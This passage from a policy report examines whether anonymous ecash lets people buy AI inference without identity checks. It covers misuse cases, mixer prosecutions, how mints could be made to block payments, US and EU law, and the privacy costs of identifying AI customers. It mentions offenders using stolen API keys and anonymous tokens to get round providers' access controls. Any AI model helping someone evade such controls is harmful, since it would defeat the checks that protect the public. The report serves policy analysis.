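| Storm-2139 | Stolen API keys | Users paid the providers, by unspecified means | Prohibited images; then a website seizure and tips | Civil suit; criminal referrals in preparation in February 2025 |
| Distillation campaigns | Fraudulent accounts and proxies | Not disclosed | Patterns in prompts, and IP addresses | Anthropic attributed them to specific laboratories |
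| Hsu, Texas | False shipping papers | Bank transfers | Transfers and shipping records served as evidence | Guilty plea in 2025 |
| Florida chip case | Alleged front company | Bank transfers | Transfers served as evidence | Charges in November 2025 |
| Parks, Nebraska | Misleading names and company details | Left the bills unpaid | Accounts and unpaid bills | A year and a day in prison |
| Zservers | Criminals leased its servers | Cryptocurrency | A server address found in a Canadian operation | Sanctions, February 2025 |
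| Aeza | Criminals leased its servers | Cryptocurrency, at least in part | Investigators traced an address to exchanges | Sanctions, July and November 2025 |
| Media Land | Criminals leased its servers | Cryptocurrency, at least in part | Advertisements on criminal forums; traced addresses | Sanctions, November 2025 |
| First VPN Service | False names | Not disclosed | A police operation against the service | Website taken down; sanctions in 2026 |

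### When the payment service was the target

Prosecutors have also charged the services that moved criminals' money, which in the early cases held their customers' funds. E-gold, founded in 1996, let people open an account with an email address and pay each other in digital units backed by gold. In 2007, the US government charged the company and its directors with conspiring to launder money and running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They pleaded guilty the next year. The founder, Douglas Jackson, received six months of home detention, and the companies had to pay a $300,000 fine.

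Liberty Reserve, in Costa Rica, was larger and more openly designed for concealment. It accepted obviously false names, including "Joe Bogus" from an undercover agent, and hid a payer's account number from the recipient for a 75-cent fee. Prosecutors shut it down in 2013 and accused it of laundering more than $6 billion. Its founder, Arthur Budovsky, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and received a 20-year sentence in 2016.

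Both services were less private than ecash because they kept central accounts. Anyone who obtained the records could see which accounts had paid each other, even if the names were false. Those records could identify people years later, as in the case of Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that pooled users' coins so that outsiders couldn't tell whose were whose. Prosecutors said that someone had paid for its domain name through Liberty Reserve, and that they traced the money back through several bitcoin transactions to an exchange account that the operator, Roman Sterlingov, had opened in his own name. He was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison in 2024. An appeals court has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

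Sterlingov's case shows why the payment method can matter even when the buyer uses a false name. A blind signature might have broken the link between the exchange and the domain name. But investigators had other evidence against him, so he might have been caught anyway.

More recent cases concern software whose operators never held users' money. Samourai Wallet coordinated groups of users who exchanged bitcoin with each other to make it harder to trace. The IRS's *Founders and CEO of cryptocurrency mixing service arrested and charged* (2024) announced charges of money laundering and unlicensed money transmitting against the two founders, who later pleaded guilty to conspiring to run a money-transmitting business that knowingly moved criminal proceeds. The IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025) reports prison terms of five years for Keonne Rodriguez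 and four for William Hill.

More than two billion dollars' worth of bitcoin passed through Samourai, and the authorities linked over 237 million dollars of it, about 12 per cent, to crime. Statements by the founders, Hill and Rodriguez, made the case much easier to prove. Hill recommended the service on a criminal forum to a user who asked how to clean "dirty" bitcoin, and Rodriguez described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin". They gave up the fees they had earned, about 6.4 million dollars.

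Tornado Cash gave its developers even less control. Users deposited cryptocurrency in smart contracts and later withdrew it to new addresses, using a cryptographic proof that they had made one of the deposits without revealing which one. The proof resembles an ecash token, except that no mint holds the money. More than a billion dollars in criminal proceeds moved through Tornado Cash, some of it from North Korean hackers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Tornado Cash Founder Roman Storm Knowingly Operated a Money Transmitting Business*.

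In August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of a money-transmitting offence but couldn't agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that prosecutors plan to retry him from 26 April 2027 on those two charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. As of late August 2026, the judge had not ruled on his request for an acquittal. His lawyers cite a Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music.

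Sanctions against the software itself failed. According to Crypto Valley Journal, an appeals court ruled in November 2024 that smart contracts nobody can change are not "property" the Treasury can sanction, and the Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025. The Justice Department also narrowed its policy in August 2025, when an official announced that it would not approve new charges of transmitting criminal money against people whose software is truly decentralised, only automates transactions between users, and never gives anyone else control of the funds.

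| Service | Who held the money | Main charge behind the conviction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-gold | The company | Unlicensed money transmitting and conspiracy to launder money | Guilty pleas, 2008; home detention for the founder |
| Liberty Reserve | The company | Conspiracy to launder money | Founder sentenced to 20 years |
| Bitcoin Fog | The operator | Money laundering and unlicensed money transmitting | Twelve and a half years; upheld on appeal |
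| Samourai Wallet | Users | Conspiracy to transmit criminal proceeds | Five and four years |
| Tornado Cash | Smart contracts | Conspiracy to run a money-transmitting business | One conviction; retrial on two charges due in April 2027 |

Operators who hold customers' money can't expect false names or weak records to protect them from prosecution. The law is less settled for developers who don't hold customers' money. Samourai's founders held none and still went to prison, but they had pleaded guilty and advertised to criminals. Storm's case could produce a ruling on developers who fought the charge.

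None of the five services was an ecash mint, so these cases don't settle how a court would treat one. A mint holds the bitcoin that backs its tokens, as e-gold's companies held gold, but it knows as little about who is paying whom as Tornado Cash's developers did. Holding that bitcoin would make it hard for a mint to rely on the Justice Department's 2025 policy. Whether a mint must be licensed or check its customers depends on where and how it operates.

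### Why anonymous purchases may be missing

Offenders may have little use for anonymous payments. A stolen key is cheaper than ecash, and a false name works at far more sellers than ecash does. Front companies can buy chips in quantities that no seller would supply for bearer tokens. Ransomware gangs have rented servers with traceable cryptocurrency for years, apparently because they thought the risk acceptable. If those methods keep working, stopping ecash would inconvenience very few offenders.

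But published cases aren't a random sample of offences. A business may notice a stolen key because its bill goes up, and a cloud company that hasn't been paid has a reason to call the police. Someone who buys ten dollars' worth of inference with ecash has cheated neither the seller nor the mint. If the buyer uses the answers to write a fraudulent letter, the victim can report the letter but probably won't know that a model wrote it, let alone how the buyer paid for the model.

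The cases could understate how often offenders use ecash if those who use it are harder to catch. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 offenders, 900 use stolen accounts or ordinary payments and 100 use ecash. If investigators catch 20 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, they will have 180 cases without ecash and 2 with it. Ecash then appears in about 1 per cent of cases, although 10 per cent of the offenders used it. A collection of nine cases would probably contain no ecash cases.

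Even without this bias, nine cases are very few. If 10 per cent of offenders used ecash and investigators caught them as often as other offenders, there would still be about a 39 per cent chance (0.9 to the power 9) that none of the nine cases involved it. So although the published record is good evidence that offenders have other ways to get AI and computing power, it is poor evidence of how many use ecash.

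The size of the bias depends on the model. If many offenders used ecash to buy access to closed models from Routstr nodes, the models' developers would presumably have noticed harmful requests from the nodes' accounts. With an open-weight model, only the seller could notice such requests, and the seller may not check for them. Successful anonymous purchases of access to open-weight models could therefore be much more common without leaving any public trace.

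AI companies could provide better evidence by publishing how the accounts they banned had paid, next to the same figures for all accounts. If anonymity mattered to offenders, prepaid cards and resellers would be more common among banned accounts than among all accounts; otherwise, free accounts, stolen keys and ordinary cards would predominate. The figures would still leave out anyone the companies failed to detect.

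Police could fill part of that gap by examining devices seized from people they found in other ways, such as through a victim's complaint. Ecash tokens are stored on the user's device, so police might find a wallet there even though the mint can't identify its owner. If a sample of fraudsters who had used AI had no ecash wallets, that would support the view that such fraudsters don't need ecash, though some might have deleted their wallets.

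Researchers could also watch what happens when a company starts to require identification for a model. If misuse of the model fell and harmful requests to sellers who take ecash rose, the people whom the check turned away would be moving to the anonymous market. If thefts of API keys rose instead, the problem would lie with the security of existing accounts. Sellers who take ecash could help without identifying anyone, by running an automatic filter over requests and publishing the proportion it flags.

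### How much crime do banks' checks stop?

Banks have long experience of identifying customers, but researchers also disagree about what it has achieved. In a 2020 article, *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money laundering policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. He also calculated that compliance costs banks and other businesses more than a hundred times as much as the authorities recover from criminals.

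Both parts of Pol's comparison are open to challenge. Nobody knows how much money criminals make. *Crypto Money Laundering* (Jiang, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that criminals launder between 2 and 5 per cent of the world's economic output each year, or 800 billion to 2 trillion dollars. The upper figure is two and a half times the lower one, so any percentage based on them is very uncertain. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that European authorities ultimately confiscated about 1.1 per cent of criminal profits, which is higher than Pol's rate but still a tiny share.

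Money recovered is also an incomplete measure of success. A bank that refuses an account to a fraudster may prevent a crime, but there will be nothing to confiscate. Bank records can also help convict someone whose money is gone. But many checks produce little that anyone uses. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, 19 banks reported spending about 2.4 billion dollars on compliance in a year and filing more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, about 4 per cent of those reports led the police to follow up. That figure may understate how useful the reports were, because the banks had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful and the police may use a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

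A more direct test comes from Colombia, which tightened its rules in 2008. Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams found that bank deposits then fell in areas with a lot of drug trafficking. The rules therefore seem to have kept some drug money out of banks, though this doesn't show that traffickers sold fewer drugs. The banks that lost deposits also lent less in other places, which hurt businesses unconnected to the drug trade.

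Estimates for cryptocurrency vary even more. Jiang contrasts Chainalysis's estimate that less than 1 per cent of transactions are linked to crime with an academic estimate of 23 per cent. The academic study, from 2019, covered bitcoin's early years, when online drug markets made up more of its use. Chainalysis counts a much larger market that includes a great deal of ordinary trading. Jiang attributes the gap mainly to differences in method and warns that both figures may be too low, because neither includes illicit money that investigators never connected to a crime.

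The record of anti-money-laundering rules is an imperfect guide to how well identity checks on AI would work. Banks mostly look for the proceeds of past crimes, whereas a seller of compute could refuse an offender something they need to commit a crime. An identity check on AI might therefore prevent more harm per customer refused than a bank's check does, especially if the model is hard to get elsewhere. It would prevent much less if the offender could steal an access key from a customer who had passed.

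## Can an ecash mint be made to check or block payments?

An ecash mint holds the money, helps settle each payment and can refuse service to any user, so a government could order it to do some of the things a bank does. But unlike a bank, a mint that signs blindly doesn't know whose money it is moving. An order to a mint can therefore affect the people who bring money in and the sellers who take it out, but it has little effect on the payments in between.

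### What an order could achieve

The simplest order would require the mint to identify everyone who buys tokens, which would give the authorities a list of names, dates and amounts. If one of 1,000 people on the list used ecash to pay for a fraudulent letter, investigators would have 1,000 suspects. The payer may not even be on the list, because buyers can give or sell their tokens to someone else.

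A mint that checked identity at redemption would mostly identify sellers, since they are the ones who turn ecash back into bitcoin. A seller could delay this check indefinitely by swapping the tokens it receives for new ones and spending those. To identify all sellers, the mint would also have to check identity at every swap.

Mints can already limit amounts. Bitcoin Magazine's *How to Guide Running an Ecash Mint* sets a maximum of 10,000 sats per incoming payment, about ten dollars at 100,000 dollars per bitcoin. This doesn't limit how much ecash one person can buy, because an anonymous customer can make many payments. No BS Bitcoin's *Cashu Nutshell v0.14.1* describes a setting that caps the total a mint can hold, which limits how much its users can lose and how much crime it can finance. A limit per person requires a login, and even then it covers only what that person buys from the mint.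 The mint can't see how much anyone holds, because people also receive tokens from each other.

Expiry dates would force long-term token holders to return to the mint. Cashu's developer, Calle, uses a similar rule in his scheme for proving what a mint owes: wallets refuse tokens from old keysets, so any old token that moves must move into the newest keyset. The mint would not learn holders' names unless it also required a login for swaps. In that case, everyone who held ecash would have to log in before the deadline, pass their tokens to someone who could, or lose the money.

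The bluntest measures affect every holder. *Cashu Nutshell v0.12.0*, from No BS Bitcoin, lists a setting that lets a mint stop issuing tokens but continue to redeem old ones. This allows an orderly closure, although the operator has no customer list to notify. The authorities could instead seize the bitcoin backing the tokens, which would make every token worthless at once, including those of a patient who had only wanted privacy. A court could let holders claim their share if they presented their tokens and proved who they were, and offenders would probably not come forward.

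### Why a mint can't freeze one person's tokens

Suppose the police ask a mint to freeze Alice's tokens. In the earlier example, she sent the mint the blinded number 14, and the mint returned 56. If the mint identified her, it has both numbers on file under her name. But her token contains neither number. When somebody spends it, the mint receives a secret that hashes to 9 and the signature 36. Any value could have been blinded to produce 14, so the mint can't work out which token to refuse.

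An ecash mint could refuse every token signed with the same key, but that would freeze the money of everyone who holds one. Circle can freeze a single address because the stablecoins in it stay linked to that address. An ecash mint has nothing like an address to block until someone presents a token, and by then that person is usually the seller.

The mint can block particular tokens if it learns their secrets, which might happen if police find them in the wallet on Alice's seized phone or if she reports the tokens stolen. It can also recognise tokens that the sender locked to a known key. The pseudonymous Bitcoin developer /dev /fd0 points out in *Censorship and Privacy in Chaumian ecash implementations* (2024) that many wallets use the key from a person's Nostr profile for this, so a mint could refuse tokens locked to that person. Another developer, who posts as conduition, replied that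 users can choose a new key.

### A login that doesn't record payments

Cashu's *NUT-22* specification lets a mint exclude people without following their payments. Alice first logs in through an identity service that the mint has chosen. Her wallet then gets a batch of access tokens (up to 50 per request in the specification's example), which the mint signs blindly, just as it signs ecash. Each time her wallet asks the mint to issue, swap or redeem ecash, it hands over one access token. The mint can tell that the request comes from someone who logged in, but not who.

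This gives the mint something close to a freeze. If it stops issuing access tokens to Alice, she can make only one request for each token she has left. The mint could also cancel all outstanding tokens and make everyone log in again, which would exclude her immediately. But her ecash would still be valid, and she could give it to a friend who can log in. The specification also allows users to pass access tokens to each other.

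People who pay for AI wouldn't necessarily have to log in to the mint. Alice hands her ecash to the seller, and only the seller contacts the mint. If she got the ecash from a friend and paid the exact amount, she would never have to log in.

The login was only a proposal when the two developers argued about it in December 2024. According to /dev /fd0, Cashu had first considered it because regulated companies asked for one. He thought that making it part of the standard would help governments pursue mints that refused to use it. Conduition answered that a government would demand identification whether or not the software made it easy, and that an operator without the feature would have to write it or shut down. Cashu's list of compatible software now shows two mint programs that support the login, Nutshell and cdk-mintd. Cashu's *Q2 2026 Highlights* (2026) reports that a dashboard for operators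 displays it. The login is optional, and cdk-mintd leaves it off by default.

### GNU Taler makes sellers visible

GNU Taler, another system based on Chaum's blind signatures, gives anonymity to payers but not to sellers. A customer transfers money from a bank account to the issuer and receives blindly signed coins. A seller who accepts a coin must deposit it with the issuer, which pays the seller's bank account. The issuer can't tell which customer spent the coin, but it has a complete record of the seller's income.

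A Cashu seller could avoid such a record by swapping the coins for new ones. Taler also lets people exchange a large coin for smaller ones, since customers need change, but anyone who knows the old coin's secret can recover the new ones. A seller who swapped a customer's coin instead of depositing it would get coins that the customer could still spend. To ensure that the new coins can be recovered from the old secret, the issuer has the wallet prepare three versions of them and checks two, chosen at random. Someone who tampers with one version has a two-in-three chance of being caught and losing the money.

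GNU Taler's *Advantages for Governments* lists what the authorities can find out: how much each customer withdrew, how much each seller received, and the contract for each sale, which typically doesn't identify the customer. A contract for AI inference might show that an unnamed person bought ten francs' worth, while the seller would still have that person's prompts.

Taler began operating in Swiss francs in May 2025, when GNU Taler (2025) called the service a public beta because no shops accepted it yet. Grothoff (2026), one of Taler's founders, reports that the VPN company NymVPN has since started accepting Taler, and that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each got past a test paywall within seconds by paying with a Taler wallet. So Taler's rules apply to whoever filled the wallet but don't stop an AI agent from spending the money.

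The terms of Taler Operations AG (2025), the Swiss issuer, show how a legal ecash service works. Customers don't have accounts, but the company records the bank accounts they pay from. Customers can withdraw up to 2,500 francs a month and 15,000 a year. Sellers may have to prove their identity, and have 30 days to respond if the company asks for information. Coins last about a year, and wallets normally renew them before they expire. If the service closes, customers lose any money they don't withdraw within three months. The company's terms for merchants don't require sellers to identify payers, but prohibit payments of more than 1,000 francs per payer.

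These limits barely restrict inference. A franc is worth more than a dollar, so the monthly allowance would buy over 500 million tokens at five dollars per million, but it would rent eight H100s for only about a week. The geographical limits are stricter, because sellers need a Swiss bank account. A foreign AI company without one couldn't take Taler directly, though a Swiss reseller could take it and sell the company's services.

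### Two kinds of central-bank ecash

BIS's *Project Tourbillon* (2023) tested whether a central bank could issue ecash to the public. Customers and sellers can use it only after a commercial bank has identified them. A customer's wallet creates coins and blinds them, her bank debits her account, and the central bank signs the coins. The seller can't pass a coin on and has to redeem it through a bank. The seller's bank therefore sees the income and has to watch for crime, while the customer stays anonymous to the seller, both banks and the central bank.

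BIS built two versions of eCash. In eCash 1.0, the central bank keeps a list of spent coins, as a Cashu mint does, and payers' anonymity is unconditional, as in Chaum's original scheme. Its weakness is that a thief who stole the central bank's signing key could forge coins that look genuine, and the bank might notice only when people redeemed suspiciously large sums.

In eCash 2.0, the central bank instead keeps a list of unspent coins and rejects any coin not on it, including forgeries. The list also shows how much money is in circulation, which no outsider can check at a Cashu mint. A customer who put her own coins on the list would reveal which were hers, so her wallet sends hashes of them through a mix network, a chain of five computers that each shuffle a batch of entries from many customers. If at least one computer keeps its shuffle secret, nobody can match the entries that went in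 with those that came out.

This makes eCash 2.0 less private. A commercial bank knows when its customer withdrew coins and in what amounts, and the central bank sees when coins join and leave the list. If the two banks pooled their records, they might link the customer to a payment statistically, especially if the batches were small. A quantum computer could also undo the mixing unless the network used encryption designed to resist one.

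In eCash 2.0, the central bank could cancel a coin directly by deleting its entry from the list, but it wouldn't know whose coin it was. In both versions, an order to freeze a customer's money could stop her from withdrawing more, but the coins she already had couldn't be found.

### Tracing with a court order

Some cryptographers have tried to make anonymity conditional. In 1992, Sebastiaan von Solms and David Naccache described a kidnapper who demands a ransom in blindly signed coins and can spend them without risk. Three years later, Markus Stadler, Jean-Marc Piveteau and Jan Camenisch proposed "fair" blind signatures, which a judge can help to trace.

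In one design for such a system, Alice's wallet encrypts a copy of each coin's secret so that only a trustee, such as a court, can read it. The wallet sends the encrypted copy to the mint with the blinded message and a proof that the two match. The mint can't read the copy, but stores it next to Alice's name. If a judge orders her money frozen, the trustee decrypts her copies and gives the secrets to the mint, which then refuses those coins. Each coin also contains an encrypted reference to its withdrawal, so police who find a coin in an AI seller's records can take it to the trustee and learn who withdrew it.

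This is the only one of these designs that would let investigators connect a particular payment for AI to a name. It also poses the greatest risk to its users' privacy, because the trustee could decrypt records without a court order, and anyone who stole its key could expose years of past payments. Several trustees could share the key, as Fedimint's guardians do, so that no single one could abuse it. The system would also have to require new encrypted copies at every swap, or the trail would end with the first person to swap the coin.

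| Design | Whom users have to trust | What the system can reveal about an AI seller's customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cashu mint with blind access tokens | The operator, with the money and to use the same keys for everyone | Who may use the mint, but not who paid |
| GNU Taler | The issuer, with the money, under an independent auditor | Who bought coins, what the seller earned and what each contract covered |
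| Tourbillon's eCash 1.0 | The central bank, to protect its key; commercial banks, to keep correct accounts | Who withdrew coins and what the seller earned |
| Tourbillon's eCash 2.0 | The same institutions, and at least one computer in the mix network | The same, and possibly who paid if the banks pool their records |
| Ecash with a tracing trustee | The issuer, with the money, and the trustee, with everyone's privacy | Who withdrew the coins for any payment, if the trustee cooperates |

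### What US law requires

FinCEN's guidance sorts people who deal in virtual currency into users, who have no duties, and administrators and exchangers, who the National Law Review says are money transmitters unless an exemption applies. An administrator issues a virtual currency as a business and has the authority to redeem it, which is a fair description of a mint. Brave New Coin's *FinCEN ruling declares asset backed cryptocurrency vendor a money transmitter* describes a 2015 ruling against a company that stored customers' precious metals and issued digital certificates of ownership that they could transfer to each other. A mint similarly holds customers' bitcoin and issues ecash that they can transfer to each other.

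A mint also differs from most privacy software because it holds customers' money. *Regulating Cryptocurrency Non Custodial Service Providers Through Bank Secrecy Act*, a law review article, argues that American AML duties don't apply to services that never hold customers' funds. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* adds that FinCEN had told prosecutors that a similar service was unlikely to be a money transmitter under its usual test, which depends on who controls the money. A mint's operator controls the bitcoin, but Fedimint is harder to classify because no guardian can move the money alone.

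A money transmitter must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions, and most states also require a licence. Federal rules specifically require it to verify and record a customer's identity for transfers of 3,000 dollars or more. Its anti-money-laundering programme must also include procedures for verifying customers, but FinCEN lets businesses adapt these procedures to the risk. So a registered mint that sold tokens only in ten-dollar batches might not have to ask every buyer for a passport.

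American policy has recently moved away from stricter rules. A 2023 proposal would have required banks and exchanges to report transactions that involved mixing, defined broadly enough that it could have included ecash. Pape's *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (2026) reports that FinCEN withdrew it in October 2026, along with a 2020 proposal on wallets whose users hold their own keys. Congress hasn't clarified the law. On 15 September, the Senate voted 49 to 50 against taking up the CLARITY Act, a bill to regulate crypto markets, according to a November 2026 EconoTimes article. Stablecoin issuers are an exception. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) proposes identification rules for them, but these wouldn't apply to an ordinary bitcoin mint.

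### The travel rule and the European ban

The "travel rule" in FATF's standards requires a financial business that sends money for a customer to give the receiving business details of the payer and recipient. In the United States, the rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. Money Laundering Bulletin's *FinCEN proposes ‘Travel Rule’ threshold cut to US$250 for international transfers* describes a plan to lower that threshold to $250 for international transfers. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN dropped the plan in November 2026.

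This rule is hard to reconcile with ecash. When a mint redeems Alice's tokens by paying an AI company over Lightning, the mint is the sender's institution but doesn't know who the sender is. To comply, it would have to identify people at redemption, which would remove the privacy of that payment. If Alice gives her tokens directly to the seller, no institution sends anything for her, so the rule doesn't apply. BIS acknowledges that the travel rule could be an obstacle even for Tourbillon, whose users all pass an identity check, and leaves the legal question open.

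The travel rule exempts small payments in the United States but not in the European Union, where it has covered transfers of any size between crypto businesses since the end of 2024. From 10 July 2027, the EU's AML regulation will also require crypto businesses to identify customers for one-off transactions below 1,000 euros. It will prohibit them from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that help customers obscure their transactions.

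A mint's operator might argue that the mint keeps no accounts. A regulator could reply that the mint holds bitcoin for customers and gives them untraceable claims to it, which has the same effect as keeping accounts. No court has decided the question. If the regulator is right, a professional mint in the EU would have to identify everyone who buys or redeems tokens, and might not be able to offer blind payments.

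### Is a small volunteer mint covered?

A mint that is open to the public in the United States can probably be made to check or block payments. FinCEN's definition of a money transmitter has no minimum turnover and doesn't require an organised business. It exempts individuals, but not companies, who transmit money only infrequently and not for profit. Someone who runs a mint for one weekend, as Bitcoin Magazine did for a special event, might qualify. A volunteer who runs one all year would struggle to show that the activity is infrequent, even if the mint charged nothing.

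Courts have also interpreted the rules broadly against small operators. Steptoe's *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation of Federal Money Transmitter Laws* describes a man who traded bitcoin for cash in his car. The court held that he was transmitting money even when the whole exchange took place inside the car. The case shows that a business can count as a money transmitter without resembling a bank, but the man traded for profit, so it doesn't settle whether the rules cover volunteers.

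European law is more favourable to hobbyists. The EU's crypto licensing rules apply to those who provide services professionally, and an unpaid volunteer could plausibly argue that their service isn't professional.

Switzerland lets small issuers operate without a banking licence, but they must still join a supervisory body and follow anti-money-laundering rules. *The FINMA Sandbox Exception* (Grothoff, 2025), a set of slides about setting up Taler's Swiss service, lists the conditions for this exemption. An issuer must hold at most a million francs in total, not earn money by lending out deposits, and warn customers that neither the regulator nor deposit insurance protects them. Membership and training cost about 2,000 francs a year, paperwork 4,000 and an external audit 5,000. Grothoff describes these as minimum costs for a tiny operation.

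A mint charging 1 sat (a tenth of a cent) per swap would need more than 11 million swaps a year to pay for this. Few volunteers could afford it. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) mentions another Swiss exception for services that limit each customer's balance to 3,000 francs, but a Cashu mint couldn't show that it qualified, because it doesn't know anyone's balance. Grothoff's approach is to limit the service so that few customers need a full check, for example by accepting only people with Swiss bank accounts, phone numbers or addresses and by keeping transactions small.

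### Moving to another mint

Conduition's main argument against /dev /fd0 was that users can leave a mint that starts to demand identification. At worst, they lose the money they stored there, a risk that small buyers already accept. The software is free, and an operator can run it from any country, so closing one mint doesn't remove the service.

Lightning makes it easier for customers to move money between mints. A customer can redeem her tokens at one mint by having it pay an invoice from another, which then issues her its own tokens. Customers can therefore use a regulated mint to move money into an unregulated one, much as they use exchanges today. The regulated mint might recognise the other mint as the recipient and refuse to pay, but it can't trace the money beyond the first recipient.

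Moving has drawbacks, though, even if the police never catch anybody. If all the large, reputable mints identified their customers, people who refused would have to trust less familiar operators, some of whom would steal their money. The mints that didn't identify customers would probably have fewer users, which would make each payer harder to hide. They would also have reason to stay small if, as /dev /fd0 argued, large mints attract the authorities wherever they operate.

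An AI seller could also blindly sign prepaid tokens for its own service instead of using an outside mint. In the United States, these would resemble a merchant's own gift cards, which are exempt from customer identification up to 2,000 dollars a day. The seller would know who had bought tokens by card but not which buyer sent a particular question. Financial regulators would have no outside mint to instruct, but a rule for AI companies could apply to the seller directly.

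### Sellers have to choose their mints

Defenders of mint-level controls can answer that AI sellers won't accept tokens from every mint. A token from an unknown mint may be worthless, so the operator of a Routstr node lists the mints it accepts. A government could require sellers to list only mints that identify everyone who buys tokens from them. People with tokens from other mints could still convert them over Lightning, but they would have to pass the approved mint's identity check to get the new tokens.

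This would screen buyers without giving sellers their names. The woman with questions about her illness would show her passport to a mint, which wouldn't know what she had bought, and the AI company wouldn't know who was asking. This would protect her privacy better than requiring the AI company to identify her. But checks at the mint would make access harder for anyone without identity documents, including an agent acting on its own.

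The rule would work best on sellers who intend to obey the law. An operator whose node already resells OpenAI's models against OpenAI's terms may not care which mints a government has approved, and OpenAI can't tell what kind of money the node accepted. There are only eight or nine Routstr nodes, so the authorities could check them all by trying to pay with tokens from unapproved mints, but operators in other countries could ignore the result.

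A person who has passed the check could also sell tokens to someone who would fail it, and the mint couldn't tell which customer had done so. Monthly limits would reduce the amount each customer could resell, but a sale of ten dollars' worth would be hard to stop. An agent could keep spending tokens that its owner had bought legitimately after the owner lost control of it.

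## What does identifying AI customers cost in privacy?

An AI company that checks its customers' identities has both their names and their questions, whereas a mint that does the checking learns their names but not what they ask an AI. Having names and questions in one place helps investigators find offenders, but it also exposes people who have done nothing wrong.

### What a verified name connects

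Suppose the woman with questions about her illness uses the same account for a year. She asks whether her employer can dismiss her for taking sick leave, pastes in a letter from her landlord, gets help with a speech for a political meeting, and uploads a spreadsheet from work. Together, these conversations reveal her health, her legal problems, her politics and some of her employer's business.

If a customer shows a passport to use an AI service, the record of her AI use can be tied to her legal name and date of birth, which also appear in her bank, medical and voting records. Had she signed up with a throwaway email address, someone who obtained the record would still have to work out whose it was. Identity checks can also make it harder to keep parts of her life separate. OpenAI lets a person verify only one account or organisation, so she couldn't use one verified account for work and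 another for private questions.

An agent's records can be more revealing than a bank's. A woman leaving a violent partner might ask an agent to find and pay for a lawyer, a new phone, a room and a one-way ticket. Her bank would record four payments, but the agent's operator might also have the instructions that explain them, the options she rejected and the date she planned to leave.

### Chat logs as evidence

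The copyright case that The New York Times and other plaintiffs brought against OpenAI shows how courts can use records that customers thought were private. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, a requirement that lasted until September.

The plaintiffs also wanted to read some of the logs, and that November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million conversations that it had sampled at random from the two years to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded business and API customers. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026 and noted that OpenAI keeps tens of billions of such logs in the ordinary course of business.

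OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work and hand over only those. The judges rejected this, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI said 99.99 per cent of the conversations had nothing to do with the news publishers' content. If so, about 2,000 of the 20 million were directly relevant. The court thought the full sample could help it assess damages and OpenAI's defence of fair use. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

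The court protected users by requiring OpenAI to remove identifying details and allowing only the lawyers to see much of the material. But a person who described her town, job and illness may still be identifiable without her name. Lermen and colleagues have shown that language models can identify people from such details. An investigator with a suspect could also ask for that person's chats directly, and a verified name would make the chats easy to find.

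A company can't hand over data it no longer has. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argues that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data or keep it longer than necessary. That advice conflicts with many identification rules, which are meant to ensure that a company still has a record when the police ask for one months later.

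### Stolen identity documents

Thieves target identity documents. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported in September that a criminal marketplace was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. Krebs found his own licence there, along with those of nine friends and relatives, all of whom had travelled on or near the dates attached to their images. The evidence pointed to IDScan, a company that checks documents for car-hire firms, cannabis shops and other businesses.

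IDScan told the Illinois attorney general that the breach affected an estimated 13 to 15 million people, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). The company didn't explain how it reached this figure. One person may have several scans on file, which could account for some of the gap between the two numbers, but probably not all of it. *Notification of Data Security Incident* (IDScan.net, 2026) gives the dates of the intrusion as April to September 2026, but the sellers claimed they had been copying data for over a year.

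A researcher quoted by Krebs warned that the scans could endanger people in hiding, such as those fleeing domestic violence or in witness protection. Software can match their faces even if they have changed their names and addresses.

Exchanges, online platforms and a government agency have had data breaches too. In 2025, criminals bribed employees of large exchanges to obtain tens of thousands of users' identity documents and transaction histories, according to Crowdfund Insider's *IDMerit's Massive KYC Breach Exposes Systemic Risks* (2026). At Coinbase, they bribed contractors' support staff, and the breach affected 69,461 customers. A breach at a support company exposed about 70,000 identity documents from Discord users who had disputed decisions about their age, according to Paganini's *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* (2026). In 2026, a breach at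 the agency that issues French identity documents affected 11.7 million people.

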